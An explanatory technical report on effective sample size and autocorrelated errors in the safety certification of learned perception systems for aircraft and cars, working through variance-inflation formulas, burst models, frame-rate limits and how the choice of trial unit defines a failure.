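# Effective sample size and statistical independence in the safety certification of learned perception

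## Why consecutive frames are not separate tests

A learned perception system is software trained on examples to interpret camera, lidar or radar readings, such as to determine where the runway lies or whether a pedestrian is crossing. Before such a system may steer an aircraft or a car, someone has to show how rarely it errs, usually from long recordings. One sensor reading and the system's output for it make up a frame. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 frames in an hour, but neighbouring frames look almost alike, and a mistake on one tends to recur on the next. The effective sample size of a recording is the number of independent tests that would measure the error rate equally well. It can be hundreds of times smaller than the number of frames, in which case a safety claim based on the number of frames is far too strong.

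### Outputs, errors and the need to count them

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway after touchdown. Its neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its heading relative to that line, so the error on each frame is a magnitude, such as 1.3 metres. A lidar detector for cars instead outputs a list of three-dimensional boxes, one for each object it finds. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) counts a box as correct if it matches a car that human annotators marked with a box and the overlap is at least half of the total volume the two boxes cover.

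For a safety claim, the analyst usually reduces each frame's result to one digit, 0 for correct and 1 for wrong. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) do this for lidar and radar in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*. They give a measurement cycle a 1 if it contains a missed object, a phantom object, a badly wrong position or speed, or an object of the wrong class. The analyst has to decide how large an error counts as wrong, because that depends on the driving function. The digits in time order form the recording's error series.

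Counting errors would be a crude way to certify conventional software. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) points out that this principle breaks down for neural networks. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains that a network's code is a short sequence of multiplications and additions, while its behavior depends on weights set by a training algorithm, and nobody can say which weight serves which requirement. Checking that tests exercise all of the code doesn't help either, since a single random input can reach 100% coverage. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) finds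 the same gaps in railway standards and adds that tests on data sets can fill part of them. Engineers therefore run the trained network on many inputs and count the errors. This count is a sample, so any conclusions drawn from it must be statistical.

### What the i.i.d. assumption buys

The textbook route from a count to a claim assumes that the tests are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.: each comes from a separate draw from one fixed distribution, so that the result of one gives no hint about the result of another. Rolls of a die fit this description. If n such tests yield a share p̂ of errors, an approximate 95% interval for the true error rate is

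p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With 100 errors in n = 10,000 frames, p̂ is 1%, the standard error is about 0.1%, and the interval runs from 0.8% to 1.2%, which is reasonably precise.

If the test turns up no errors, this formula gives an interval of zero width, which is absurd, so the rule of three is used instead. If the true probability of failure in one test is p, the probability that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of no failures, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Ten thousand independent tests without a failure therefore support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.03%. The 95% describes the procedure, which sets the bound too low in at most about one case in twenty. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*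 explains how drug-safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that no patient in a trial has shown.

Both results depend on independence. The rule of three relies on it in the exponent, because only the probabilities of independent events multiply in this way. If the 10,000 frames fall into 100 blocks of 100, and all frames in a block share one result, then the system had only 100 chances to fail. The probability of a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, and the bound is about 3%, a hundred times weaker than for 10,000 independent frames. The interval relies on independence in the division by n, which is correct only if chance deviations in different frames are free to cancel one another.

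Frames in real recordings fall somewhere between independent draws and blocks of identical frames. Berk and colleagues give the standard formulas for counts of sensor errors, which require errors to be independent from one measurement cycle to the next and the probability of error to be constant. They state that lidar and radar sensors meet neither condition.

### Why errors persist

The most obvious reason is that the scene changes little between frames. A car at 50 km/h moves less than half a metre between two frames of a 30 Hz camera, and a pedestrian half hidden behind a van stays half hidden for many frames. *Sampling Strategies for Efficient Training of Deep Learning Object Detection Algorithms* (2025) reports the same for video of a mechanical gripper, where the objects moved so slowly relative to the frame rate that successive frames were redundant, so the researchers skipped frames.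 Detection difficulty also persists between frames. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes the key technical concern in bounding missed detections as the likelihood that an unsafe region which is hard to detect at one moment will be hard to detect at the next.

Other causes lie outside the objects, and Berk and colleagues sort them by how long they last. In fast-moving traffic, a low sun that blinds an optical sensor, a strong gust of rain or an object that reflects little light acts for only a few seconds, but that is enough to spoil many measurement cycles in a row. The general weather lasts for minutes or hours, and Berk and colleagues treat it as a change in the overall error rate, not as the main cause of runs of errors. Dirt on the lens can last longer than either, since it stays until somebody wipes it off. The division is largely a modelling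 choice, because over a whole day of testing, a wet hour with many errors is also a cluster.

The network adds no randomness of its own either. Developers commonly freeze the weights before the system enters service, and Dmitriev and colleagues restrict their analysis to such networks. A frozen network always computes the same output from the same image, so running it again repeats any miss, whereas a human inspector may notice a missed crack on a second look. When two images are nearly identical, the outputs are usually nearly the same.

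Errors do not always form unbroken runs. When a detection is near the acceptance threshold, small changes in the image can switch it on and off. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) includes a drive through rain at night in which the system's confidence rose, dropped and recovered, and was about 0.05 at the stopping distance, where the study required 0.75. Errors on such a drive would be intermittent. They would still not be independent, since they would be more frequent during the rainy night than elsewhere, but anyone who looked only for unbroken runs would underestimate the dependence.

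### Autocorrelation in twenty frames

Here is an error series of 20 frames with one burst, that is, one unbroken run of wrong frames:

0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0

Five of the 20 frames are wrong, an error rate of 25%, and all five are consecutive. If the errors were placed at random, the chance of this would be only 1 in 969. Whether one frame is wrong is a strong clue to whether the next one is. Four of the five wrong frames are followed by another wrong frame (80%), compared with one of the fourteen correct frames that have a successor (7%).

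Autocorrelation measures this. At lag k, it is the correlation between errors k frames apart, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if one carries no information about the other. In the series above, it is about 0.72 at lag 1, 0.43 at lag 2 and 0.15 at lag 3. The series is too short for the values at longer lags to mean much.

A single correlation value for each lag makes sense only if the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour, including its error rate and the correlation at each lag, does not change over time. Perception often breaks this condition. During an approach, the target grows in the image, and *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) notes that for some systems overestimates of distance may shrink as the vehicle comes closer. According to the same paper, overestimates that are adjacent in time should be positively correlated,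 so errors during a single approach can persist from frame to frame while their typical size changes.

*Designing a Satellite Serviced Quantum Network Backbone for Concurrent Global Connectivity* (2026), a paper on satellite links, defines the effective sample size as the number of independent samples that would give the mean the same variance as the correlated ones do. The definition is the same in any field with correlated measurements. If the correlation in the short series were 0.72 between adjacent frames and fell by the same proportion with each further frame, the twenty frames would be equivalent to roughly three independent ones (the next section gives the formula, with the widened interval). This estimate is crude, but it fits the recording, which contains one failure that lasted five frames.

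### Two separate harms

Correlation between consecutive frames weakens the evidence from a test. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) explains the problem for simulations of fluid flow, and the same explanation applies to driving data: analysts who ignore correlation overestimate the number of independent observations, and their confidence intervals come out too narrow. In driving data, the number of data points far exceeds the number of independent observations. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), 500 simulated runs towards an obstacle produced 181,000 data points, about 360 per run. The validation part of nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, has 6,019 annotated frames, but they come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction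 in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore computes its uncertainties by resampling whole scenes rather than single frames.

Patel and Jung's results show how much this can matter. They asked whether lidar detectors kept the share of wrong detections below a set limit on nuScenes and KITTI, two public driving datasets. When they treated each recorded sequence as the independent unit, neither dataset had enough sequences to show that any limit was met.

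Correlated errors also make runs of wrong frames more likely in service, and this harm would remain even if the test were large enough to measure the error rate perfectly. Suppose a system errs on 1% of frames. If its errors are independent, the chance that two given neighbouring frames are both wrong is 1 in 10,000. If a wrong frame is followed by another wrong frame 80% of the time, the chance is 1 in 125, eighty times higher, with the same 1% error rate. For ten given frames in a row, a third of a second at 30 Hz, the chance is 10⁻²⁰ if errors are independent and about 1 in 750 if the 80% persistence holds at every step.

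Long runs of perception errors are the main danger. Berk and colleagues note that an error in a single measurement cycle typically leads to no unsafe behaviour, because driver assistance functions react only to information that stays consistent over several cycles. This protects well against scattered errors but poorly against bursts. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, gives an example in which repeated errors in the position of an oncoming vehicle add up to a wrong estimate of its speed, and the car turns left in front of it. The hazard here comes from the sequence of errors, although the perception component works one frame at a time.

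*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used simulation to vary how often a car detected the vehicle it was following and how long the gaps in detection lasted. More frequent detection prevented more collisions up to a frequency of about 75%, beyond which the success rate stopped improving. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect. The 75% figure comes from one simulated manoeuvre and should not be applied to runways. But the experiment shows that even a precisely measured average error rate can miss the property that determines whether the car crashes.

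### Independence is not representativeness

Independence is about how the samples relate to one another, while representativeness is about how they relate to the operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, light and manoeuvres for which the applicant wants approval. Suppose a tester picks one random frame from each of 10,000 separate drives by different cars on different roads, all in dry summer daylight. The frames are close to independent and identically distributed, so the rule of three holds, but its bound of 0.03% applies only to dry summer daylight. If instead a single car drives for one week and meets sun, rain and snow in the right proportions, the mix of weather is representative, but the snow frames may all come from one camera, on one road, during one shower, and so be far from independent.

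Correlation between frames and the mix of test conditions need different remedies. Keeping only one frame in every ten seconds of a recording lowers the correlation between the remaining frames, but it doesn't add missing conditions such as snow. To address the mix of conditions, Berk and colleagues divide the test time according to the region's weather. In their worked example, this is 65% sunny, 15% rainy, 5% snowy and 15% cloudy. They acknowledge that the chance of rain varies with geography, so the plan fits only one region. Farooq et al. (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, address the two problems separately. They compute their main results per recording because neighbouring frames would inflate the effective sample size, and they also caution that the results may not carry over to other robots, sensors or environments.

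Patel and Jung's detector rejects uncertain detections using a threshold with a statistical guarantee, which holds only for data distributed like the data used to select the threshold. When they applied thresholds selected in clear weather to data from rain and treated frames as independent, some thresholds broke the limit they had met in clear weather. But frames within a recorded sequence are dependent, and when they treated each sequence as the independent unit instead, they had too few rainy sequences to tell whether the limit held.

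## How correlation widens the uncertainty of an error rate

When errors persist from frame to frame, the analyst corrects the textbook interval by multiplying the variance under its square root by the autocorrelation time τ. If neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, τ can be 19, which makes the interval more than four times as wide. The correction comes from the variance of a mean, and it applies here because an error rate is the mean of the 0s and 1s in the error series.

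### The variance of a correlated mean

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the errors in one recording. If the series is stationary, every error has the same variance σ², and any two errors k frames apart have the covariance σ²ρ(k). The variance of a sum equals the sum of the covariances of all pairs of terms, including each term paired with itself. Picture these covariances in a square table with n rows and n columns. The n cells on the diagonal each hold σ². The cells k steps from the diagonal each hold σ²ρ(k), and there are n − k of them above the diagonal and n − k below. The table therefore adds up to

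σ²[n + 2 Σ (n − k)ρ(k)],

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. The mean is the sum divided by n, so dividing this total by n² gives its variance:

Var(x̄) = (σ²/n)[1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n)ρ(k)].

For independent errors every ρ(k) is zero, the bracket equals 1, and the textbook σ²/n remains. Positive correlations make the bracket larger. If the recording is much longer than the stretch over which errors stay correlated, k/n is tiny at every lag that matters, and the bracket approaches

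τ = 1 + 2 Σ ρ(k), summed over all lags k ≥ 1.

The variance is then σ²τ/n. A set of n/τ independent errors would give the same variance, so n_eff = n/τ, and the corrected interval for an error rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)τ/n).

Its half-width grows with the square root of τ.

The twenty-frame series with five consecutive errors is too short for the interval formula to be usable. With ρ(k) = 0.72ᵏ, τ ≈ 6.1 and n/τ ≈ 3.3. The exact bracket, which includes only lags that fit into twenty frames, is 5.2 and gives 3.8 effective samples. The half-width of the interval around the error rate of 25% grows from 19 to 43 percentage points, which puts the lower end below zero. Even 43 points understates the uncertainty, because the usual estimate of σ² from a correlated series is too low on average, as *Effective number of observations and unbiased estimators of variance for autocorrelated data* (Zięba,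 2010) shows. The shortfall is 1/n_eff of the true value, or about a quarter here. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* also replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value of Student's t distribution with n_eff − 1 degrees of freedom, which is above 3 for so few samples.

Zięba traces the variance formula to 1935 and finds n_eff under about ten names, because researchers in meteorology, acoustics and other fields kept deriving it independently. One derivation came from a problem close to the present one. John Hammersley spent much of the Second World War testing anti-aircraft radars and the "predictors" that calculated where a moving aircraft would be when the shell arrived. According to Grimmett and Welsh, in *John Michael Hammersley*, trials of this equipment led to his first publication, which followed a 1946 symposium on autocorrelation and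 drew on work by a fellow officer named Bayley.

### First-order autoregressive errors

To get numbers out of the formula one needs ρ(k) at every lag, and a model supplies it. The most common is the first-order autoregressive series, in which each error equals a fixed fraction φ of the previous error plus fresh random noise:

xᵢ = φxᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ.

This suits an error magnitude, such as a runway system's sideways error in metres measured from its long-run average. Because the fresh noise is independent of everything earlier, the correlation shrinks by the factor φ with each further frame, so ρ(k) = φᵏ. The sum φ + φ² + φ³ + … equals φ/(1 − φ), and therefore

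τ = 1 + 2φ/(1 − φ) = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

For φ = 0.9, the variance inflation factor (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) is 1.9/0.1 = 19, so 10,000 frames are worth about 526 independent ones. The true standard error is √19 ≈ 4.36 times the one calculated by assuming independence. An analyst who ignores the correlation therefore reports a 95% interval that extends only 1.96/4.36 ≈ 0.45 true standard errors to each side of the estimate. If the estimate is normally distributed, this interval contains the true error rate about 35% of the time instead of 95%.

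The loss of effective sample size depends strongly on φ. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, applied the same formula to the errors of 61 forecasts from GraphCast, a learned weather model, with starting dates six days apart. At 35 days ahead, the errors of neighbouring forecasts had a correlation φ of only 0.08, which reduced the 61 forecasts to about 52 effective ones. Most of the forecast error changes within six days, whereas most of a perception system's error persists over the thirtieth of a second between camera frames.

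Authors define τ in two ways that differ by a factor of two, and mixing them up doubles or halves the calculated effective sample size. *Autocorrelations in the totally asymmetric simple exclusion process and Nagel-Schreckenberg model* (2010), a study of traffic models, uses half the sum of ρ over all lags, which equals ½ + Σρ(k) over positive lags k. The variance of the mean is then 2τσ²/n. Doubling this τ converts it to the convention used here. Testing software on independent errors shows which convention it uses, since τ should be 1 in this report's convention and ½ in the other.

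Two related quantities are easily confused with the autocorrelation time and its halved version. *Algorithms for Dynamical Fermions*, on simulations in particle physics, sums the correlations alone, calls the result A and divides n by 1 + 2A. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, writes τ for the time constant of an exponential decay and divides n by 2τ. At φ = 0.9, the autocorrelation time is 19, the halved version is 9.5, A is 9 and the time constant is 9.49 frames. Dividing 10,000 frames by 9.5 instead of 19 gives 1,053 samples, twice the right number.

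### Errors that come in bursts

The simplest model of a correlated 0/1 error series is a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance that the next frame is wrong depends only on whether the current one is. The autoregressive formula doesn't fit such a series because it produces values other than 0 and 1. Let α be the probability that a correct frame is followed by a wrong one, which starts a burst, and β the probability that a wrong frame is followed by a correct one, which ends it. In the long run bursts start as often as they end, so (1 − p)α = pβ, where p is the error rate. This gives p = α/(α + β). The mean burst length L is 1/β.

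To find ρ(k), let qₖ be the probability that a frame is wrong given that the frame k places earlier was wrong. Frame k + 1 is wrong either because the burst goes on or because a new one starts:

qₖ₊₁ = qₖ(1 − β) + (1 − qₖ)α = α + (1 − α − β)qₖ.

The long-run rate p satisfies the same equation, p = α + (1 − α − β)p. Subtracting one from the other shows that the gap qₖ − p shrinks by the factor 1 − α − β at every frame. It starts at 1 − p, since q₀ = 1. The probability that both frames are wrong is pqₖ, so their covariance is

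pqₖ − p² = p(1 − p)(1 − α − β)ᵏ.

Dividing by the variance p(1 − p) gives

ρ(k) = (1 − α − β)ᵏ.

The correlation thus decays geometrically, as in the autoregressive series, with 1 − α − β in the place of φ, and

τ = (2 − α − β)/(α + β).

Multiplying τ by p(1 − p) gives αβ(2 − α − β)/(α + β)³. Mizera, Pang and Yuan (2015) derive this expression in *Reviving the Two-state Markov Chain Approach (Technical Report)* for estimating how often a simulated gene network is in a given set of states. *Predicting the statistical error of analog particle tracing Monte Carlo* (2024) expresses the same kind of variance as the ordinary binomial term plus a correction for the dependence between consecutive trials.

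The earlier example of a 1% error rate with 80% persistence has β = 0.2, α ≈ 0.002 and τ ≈ 8.9. With 100 errors in 10,000 frames, the interval runs from 0.4% to 1.6%, compared with 0.8% to 1.2% if the frames were independent. At the same error rate, a τ of 19 would require bursts of about ten frames, and the interval would run from 0.15% to 1.85%. The 100 errors would then belong to only about ten bursts, which helps explain why the interval is so wide.

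When errors are rare, α is negligible and τ is close to 2L − 1, nearly twice the mean burst length. If all bursts had the same length, τ would be about L, because the only uncertainty would be how many occur. In the Markov chain, burst lengths also vary, and the few long bursts among many short ones add to the variance. For rare and independent bursts of any kind, τ is approximately the mean of the squared length divided by the mean length, so a handful of very long failures can dominate τ even if the typical burst is short.

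The chain unrealistically assumes that a burst always has the same chance β of ending at the next frame, however long it has lasted and whatever is causing it. Mizera and colleagues point out that reducing a richer system to two states does not in general produce a Markov chain, and perception errors are an example. Suppose a 30 Hz camera meets spells of heavy rain that last ten seconds on average and fill 2% of the time. Half the frames in a spell, chosen at random, are wrong, and all other frames are right. The error rate is again 1%. Unbroken bursts last only two frames on average, so a chain fitted to neighbouring frames gives τ ≈ 2.9, which makes an hour of video equivalent to about 37,000 independent samples. But the errors stay clustered for as long as the rain lasts, and summing their correlation over all lags gives τ ≈ 291, or about 370 samples. The fitted chain reproduces the error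 rate and the correlation between neighbouring frames, but it overstates the number of independent samples a hundredfold.

### Why a faster camera adds almost nothing

So far τ has been a number of frames, and it changes when the frame rate changes, although the rain and the road stay the same. What persists in the world persists for some number of seconds. Suppose the correlation between two errors decays exponentially with the time between them and falls to 1/e after a correlation time constant T₀. Frames that lie Δt seconds apart then have a lag-one correlation of φ = exp(−Δt/T₀). Putting this into n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) gives, for a recording of T seconds with n frames, the formula in Zięba:

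n_eff = n tanh(T/(2nT₀)).

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which nearly equals its argument when the argument is small. As n grows, the factor n cancels, and n_eff approaches T/(2T₀). The table applies this to one hour of video with a time constant of one second.

| Frame rate | Frames in an hour | Correlation between neighbours | τ in frames | Effective samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per second | 108,000 | 0.967 | 60.0 | 1,800 |
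| 6 per second | 21,600 | 0.846 | 12.0 | 1,796 |
| 1 per second | 3,600 | 0.368 | 2.2 | 1,664 |
| 1 every 10 seconds | 360 | 0.00005 | 1.0 | 360 |

Going from one frame per second to thirty multiplies the frames by 30 but the effective samples by only 1.08. No frame rate can yield more than 1,800 effective samples from the hour, or one every two seconds, so doubling them requires another hour of driving. Zięba plots the same levelling-off for a 286-second recording with a time constant of 239 milliseconds, where the ceiling is about 598 effective samples.

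The bottom row shows the opposite mistake, which is to thin a recording until its frames are independent. Frames ten seconds apart are practically independent, so the textbook interval applies to them without correction, but only 360 remain, and the thinning has discarded four fifths of the evidence.

Real errors usually include some noise that is independent from frame to frame. A faster camera helps average out that noise, but the gain is small. If the independent noise makes up a quarter of the error variance and the rest has the assumed one-second time constant, the ceiling on the hour's effective sample size rises from 1,800 to 2,400. All these figures depend on that time constant. Errors from a low sun that blinds a camera for ten seconds would have a longer one, and doubling the time constant halves the ceiling.

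### One recording, several effective sample sizes

The effective sample size of a dataset depends on what the analyst is estimating. The derivation above was for the mean of x. To estimate something else from the same frames, the analyst puts a different series into the formula, with different correlations. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for judging the quality of medical data, lists effective sample size as a measure with a value between zero and the number of samples, which could lead readers to think, wrongly, that a dataset has only one.

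In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) warn that the term "effective sample size" is misleading in Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of simulation methods in which each random draw starts from the previous one. Correlated draws with an effective sample size of n_eff are equivalent to n_eff independent draws only for estimating the mean. The equivalent number can be very different for another quantity.

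The variance of the errors is the easiest case to work out. Estimating it means averaging squared deviations, so the uncertainty depends on the correlation between the squares. If the errors are Gaussian (following a bell curve) with mean zero and variance σ², the squares of two errors with correlation ρ have covariance 2σ⁴ρ², and each square has variance 2σ⁴. The correlation between the squares is therefore ρ². In the autoregressive series with φ = 0.9, this correlation is multiplied by 0.81 with each frame of separation, rather than 0.9, so τ = 1.81/0.19 ≈ 9.5. The 10,000 frames that were equivalent to 526 independent samples for estimating the mean error are equivalent to about 1,050 for estimating the variance. The halved convention also gives 9.5 for the mean, so a report that states "τ = 9.5" without naming the statistic and the convention is ambiguous.

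For a quantile, such as the error magnitude that 95% of frames stay below, Vehtari and colleagues replace each error with 0 or 1 according to which side of the quantile it falls on. The quantile's effective sample size equals that of this 0/1 series. For the median of the Gaussian series with φ = 0.9, the correlation of the 0/1 series at lag k is (2/π) arcsin ρ(k), and τ is about 13. For a 0/1 series marking the top 1% of errors, τ is only about 6, so the 10,000 frames have an effective sample size of roughly 1,700.

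Even so, the rate of a rare failure remains uncertain. A rate of 1% in 1,700 independent samples means about 17 expected events, which leaves a relative standard error of about a quarter. More importantly, the low τ is a property of Gaussian errors. In a Gaussian series, a very large error needs an unusual coincidence of noise, and it starts to shrink back towards the average on the next frame. Perception systems also make large errors that persist. Suppose a position estimate normally jitters by half a metre (one standard deviation), independently from frame to frame. In one frame in a thousand, the system has locked on to the wrong line and is off by a further five metres, and each lock lasts 100 frames on average. For the mean error of this system, τ is again 19, but for the event "off by more than 2.5 metres" it is 199. A million frames therefore contain about 53,000 effective samples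 of the mean error but only 5,000 of the dangerous event. The thousand or so dangerous frames come from about ten lock-ons.

The two systems have the same τ for the mean, but their τ for the tail event differs by a factor of more than thirty. An analyst who computes τ from error magnitudes and applies it to a failure rate could therefore overestimate or underestimate the uncertainty. Vehtari and colleagues observe in simulations that tail quantiles often have a smaller effective sample size than the mean or median, in which case the analyst would underestimate it. The safe course is to define the failure first, use that definition to convert the recording into 0s and 1s, and compute τ from that series.

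An estimate of the correlation between two series also has an effective sample size. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) studies correlations between weather records from different places. Forty years of monthly values give 480 observations, but for estimating such a correlation they were equivalent to about 50 independent observations under one pattern of autocorrelation and about 25 under another.

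### Where the formula breaks down

All of this assumes stationarity, which a trend violates. Suppose the error rate climbs from 0.5% to 1.5% over an hour as dusk falls. The formula will put an interval around the average of 1%, but the system had no constant error rate for the interval to contain, and after another hour of dusk the average would be higher. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* therefore adds a second test to the corrected interval. It fits a straight line to the series and accepts the mean only if the total change along the line stays within the user's tolerance. A landing approach would fail this test every time because the errors change with distance by design, so it makes more sense to treat the whole approach as one observation.

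A second condition is that the correlations fall fast enough for their sum to be finite. *Designing a Satellite Serviced Quantum Network Backbone for Concurrent Global Connectivity* states the large-sample formula only under mixing conditions, which require distant parts of the series to be nearly independent. If ρ(k) falls as slowly as 1/√(k + 1), errors 100 frames apart still have a correlation of 0.1, the sum grows without limit, and τ has no fixed value. By the exact formula, 10,000 such frames are equivalent to about 38 independent samples and a million to about 376, so a hundred times more data yields only about ten times as many effective samples. If the errors share a cause that never changes during the test, such as a badly mounted camera, the correlation levels off above zero and n_eff stops growing.

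Even when both conditions hold, n/τ can be wrong for short recordings. With 100 frames and φ = 0.99, τ is 199 and n/τ is about half a sample, which is impossible because a single frame already counts as one. Using the exact bracket, with its factors (1 − k/n), gives an n_eff of 1.4. Zięba shows that the exact n_eff is never below 1. It can exceed n if some correlations are negative, as when errors tend to alternate in sign, but he notes that nearly all autocorrelated processes in nature have positive correlations.

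The hardest failure to notice comes from having few recordings, because the correlations must be estimated from the data, which may not cover every condition. Fang, Cao and Skeel (2017), in *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size*, show this with a simulated point that moves through an L-shaped region and rarely turns the corner. In one run, the point stayed in one arm for about the first 1,000 steps, while the effective sample size for one of its two coordinates rose far above 100, which many users would accept as plenty. That estimate fell sharply when the point first turned the corner. The estimate for the other coordinate had been lower all along, and Fang and colleagues recommend looking for the quantity with the longest τ, even if it is not the one of interest.

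A long drive in dry weather resembles the first 1,000 steps, because its n_eff may look large until the rain starts. Vehtari and colleagues warn that, for this reason, an effective sample size estimated from a single run can be far too high. They combine several runs from different starting points and compare the spread between runs with the spread within them. If each run stays stuck in its own region, their estimate drops to roughly the number of distinct regions found. The equivalent in testing is a set of recordings from different places and days. The causes of error that these recordings share need a separate analysis.

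## Defining the failure event: single frames, runs of errors and filtered outputs

The definition of a failure depends on both the threshold for the size of the error and the trial, which is the unit in which the analyst counts successes and failures.

### Choosing the trial

Suppose a pedestrian is in view of a 20 Hz sensor for ten seconds, and the system misses her in the last 40 of the 200 frames. The error rate per frame is 20%. The error rate per tracked object is zero, because the system detected her in the other frames. The error rate per encounter is 100%, because the system lost her in the last two seconds, when the car had to brake. If it had missed her in the first 40 frames instead, the error rate per frame would be the same, but the encounter would probably count as a success.

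Frames are plentiful and easy to score automatically, but an encounter or a landing approach is closer to the accident that the safety target is meant to prevent. Treating each encounter or approach as one trial with a single result also removes the need to assume that errors in its frames are independent, although the trials themselves may still depend on one another.

Safety targets are usually stated per operating hour. In their worked example, Berk and colleagues require fewer than 10⁻⁷ safety-relevant errors per hour. If failures occur at a rate λ per hour and a trial lasts t hours, the probability of a failure in one trial is 1 − exp(−λt), which is very nearly λt when failures are rare. With m trials in an hour, a target of λ per hour becomes λ/m per trial. The table gives the per-trial targets for a car that tracks 500 objects an hour and must give way to ten of them (both numbers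 are invented).

| Trial | Trials in an hour | Target per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Frame, at 20 per second | 72,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Tracked object | 500 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Encounter in which the car must give way | 10 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Hour of driving | 1 | 10⁻⁷ |

For an aircraft that makes one approach in every two flight hours, the same hourly target allows 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per approach. These conversions depend on how often the trial occurs, which varies with the operating conditions. A car in a city centre gives way far more than ten times an hour, so it needs a stricter target per encounter than a car on a motorway.

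The per-frame target is correct only if each failure lasts a single frame. If failures last 40 frames, as in the pedestrian example, the same hourly failure rate produces 40 times as many wrong frames, and the tolerable share of wrong frames rises to 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹. Converting between per-frame and hourly rates therefore requires knowing how long failures last.

A claim of "below 10⁻⁷" means little without its unit. At 20 frames per second, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per frame would allow 0.0072 single-frame failures an hour, or one every 139 hours. Using a larger unit with a correspondingly looser target does not reduce the testing required. By the rule of three, a target of 10⁻⁸ per encounter takes 3 × 10⁸ independent encounters without a failure. At ten encounters an hour, that is 3 × 10⁷ hours, the same as for a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

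### Rates for runs of errors

Driver assistance functions mostly ignore errors in single measurement cycles, so a natural failure event is a run of several wrong cycles. Berk and colleagues define a separate rate for each minimum run length. The rate λ₁ covers runs of at least one wrong cycle, λ₂ covers runs of at least two, and so on. A run of four therefore counts once towards each of λ₁ to λ₄.

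The rates follow from a chain of conditional probabilities. Let c₁ be the probability that a correct cycle is followed by a wrong one, c₂ the probability that a run with one wrong cycle continues to a second, and cⱼ the probability that a run of j − 1 wrong cycles continues to a j-th. Among a large number of cycles, suppose n₀ are correct. Then n₀c₁ cycles are the first in a run, n₀c₁c₂ are the second, and so on. All these numbers add up to the total, so the share of correct cycles is

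P₀ = 1/(1 + c₁ + c₁c₂ + c₁c₂c₃ + …).

With a cycle time t_c, the rates are

λ₁ = P₀c₁/t_c and λⱼ = λⱼ₋₁cⱼ.

Unlike the two-state Markov chain, this scheme lets the chance that a run continues depend on how long it has already lasted.

Suppose a sensor with a cycle time of 0.05 seconds errs on 1% of cycles. If the errors are independent, every cⱼ is 0.01. If each error persists into the next cycle with probability 0.9, then c₁ is about 0.001 and every later cⱼ is 0.9.

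| | Independent errors | Persistence of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁, runs of at least one, per hour | 713 | 72 |
| λ₂, at least two | 7.1 | 65 |
| λ₃, at least three | 0.07 | 58 |
| λ₅, at least five | 0.000007 | 47 |
| Probability that five given cycles are all wrong | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0066 |

The probabilities in the last row are 0.01⁵ and 0.01 × 0.9⁴. The sensor with persistent errors produces a run of five or more wrong cycles about every 76 seconds, whereas the sensor with independent errors does so once in 16 years of continuous operation. Yet the sensor with persistent errors looks ten times better if λ₁ is the only measure, because its wrong cycles fall into fewer runs.

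Multiplying 0.0066 by the 72,000 cycles in an hour gives 472, ten times the 47 runs in the table. The product includes every group of five consecutive wrong cycles, and a run that reaches five cycles contains ten such groups on average. An analyst who slides a five-cycle window along the recording and counts the hits therefore counts each failure about ten times, and these hits are strongly correlated.

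Once the analyst has chosen the run length j that matters, λⱼ accounts fully for the dependence within runs. Berk and colleagues argue that runs, if rare, are approximately independent of one another over long periods, so the standard formulas for counts apply to runs even though they don't apply to cycles. The drawback is less data, since a recording never has more long runs than short ones.

That argument holds only if runs are scattered in time, and often they aren't. In the earlier example with spells of heavy rain, the 30 Hz camera produces about 34 runs of five or more wrong frames in an hour, but they come from only about seven spells. Treating the runs as independent would still overstate the evidence. Using a separate error rate for each kind of weather removes this clustering only if the test records the weather at each moment.

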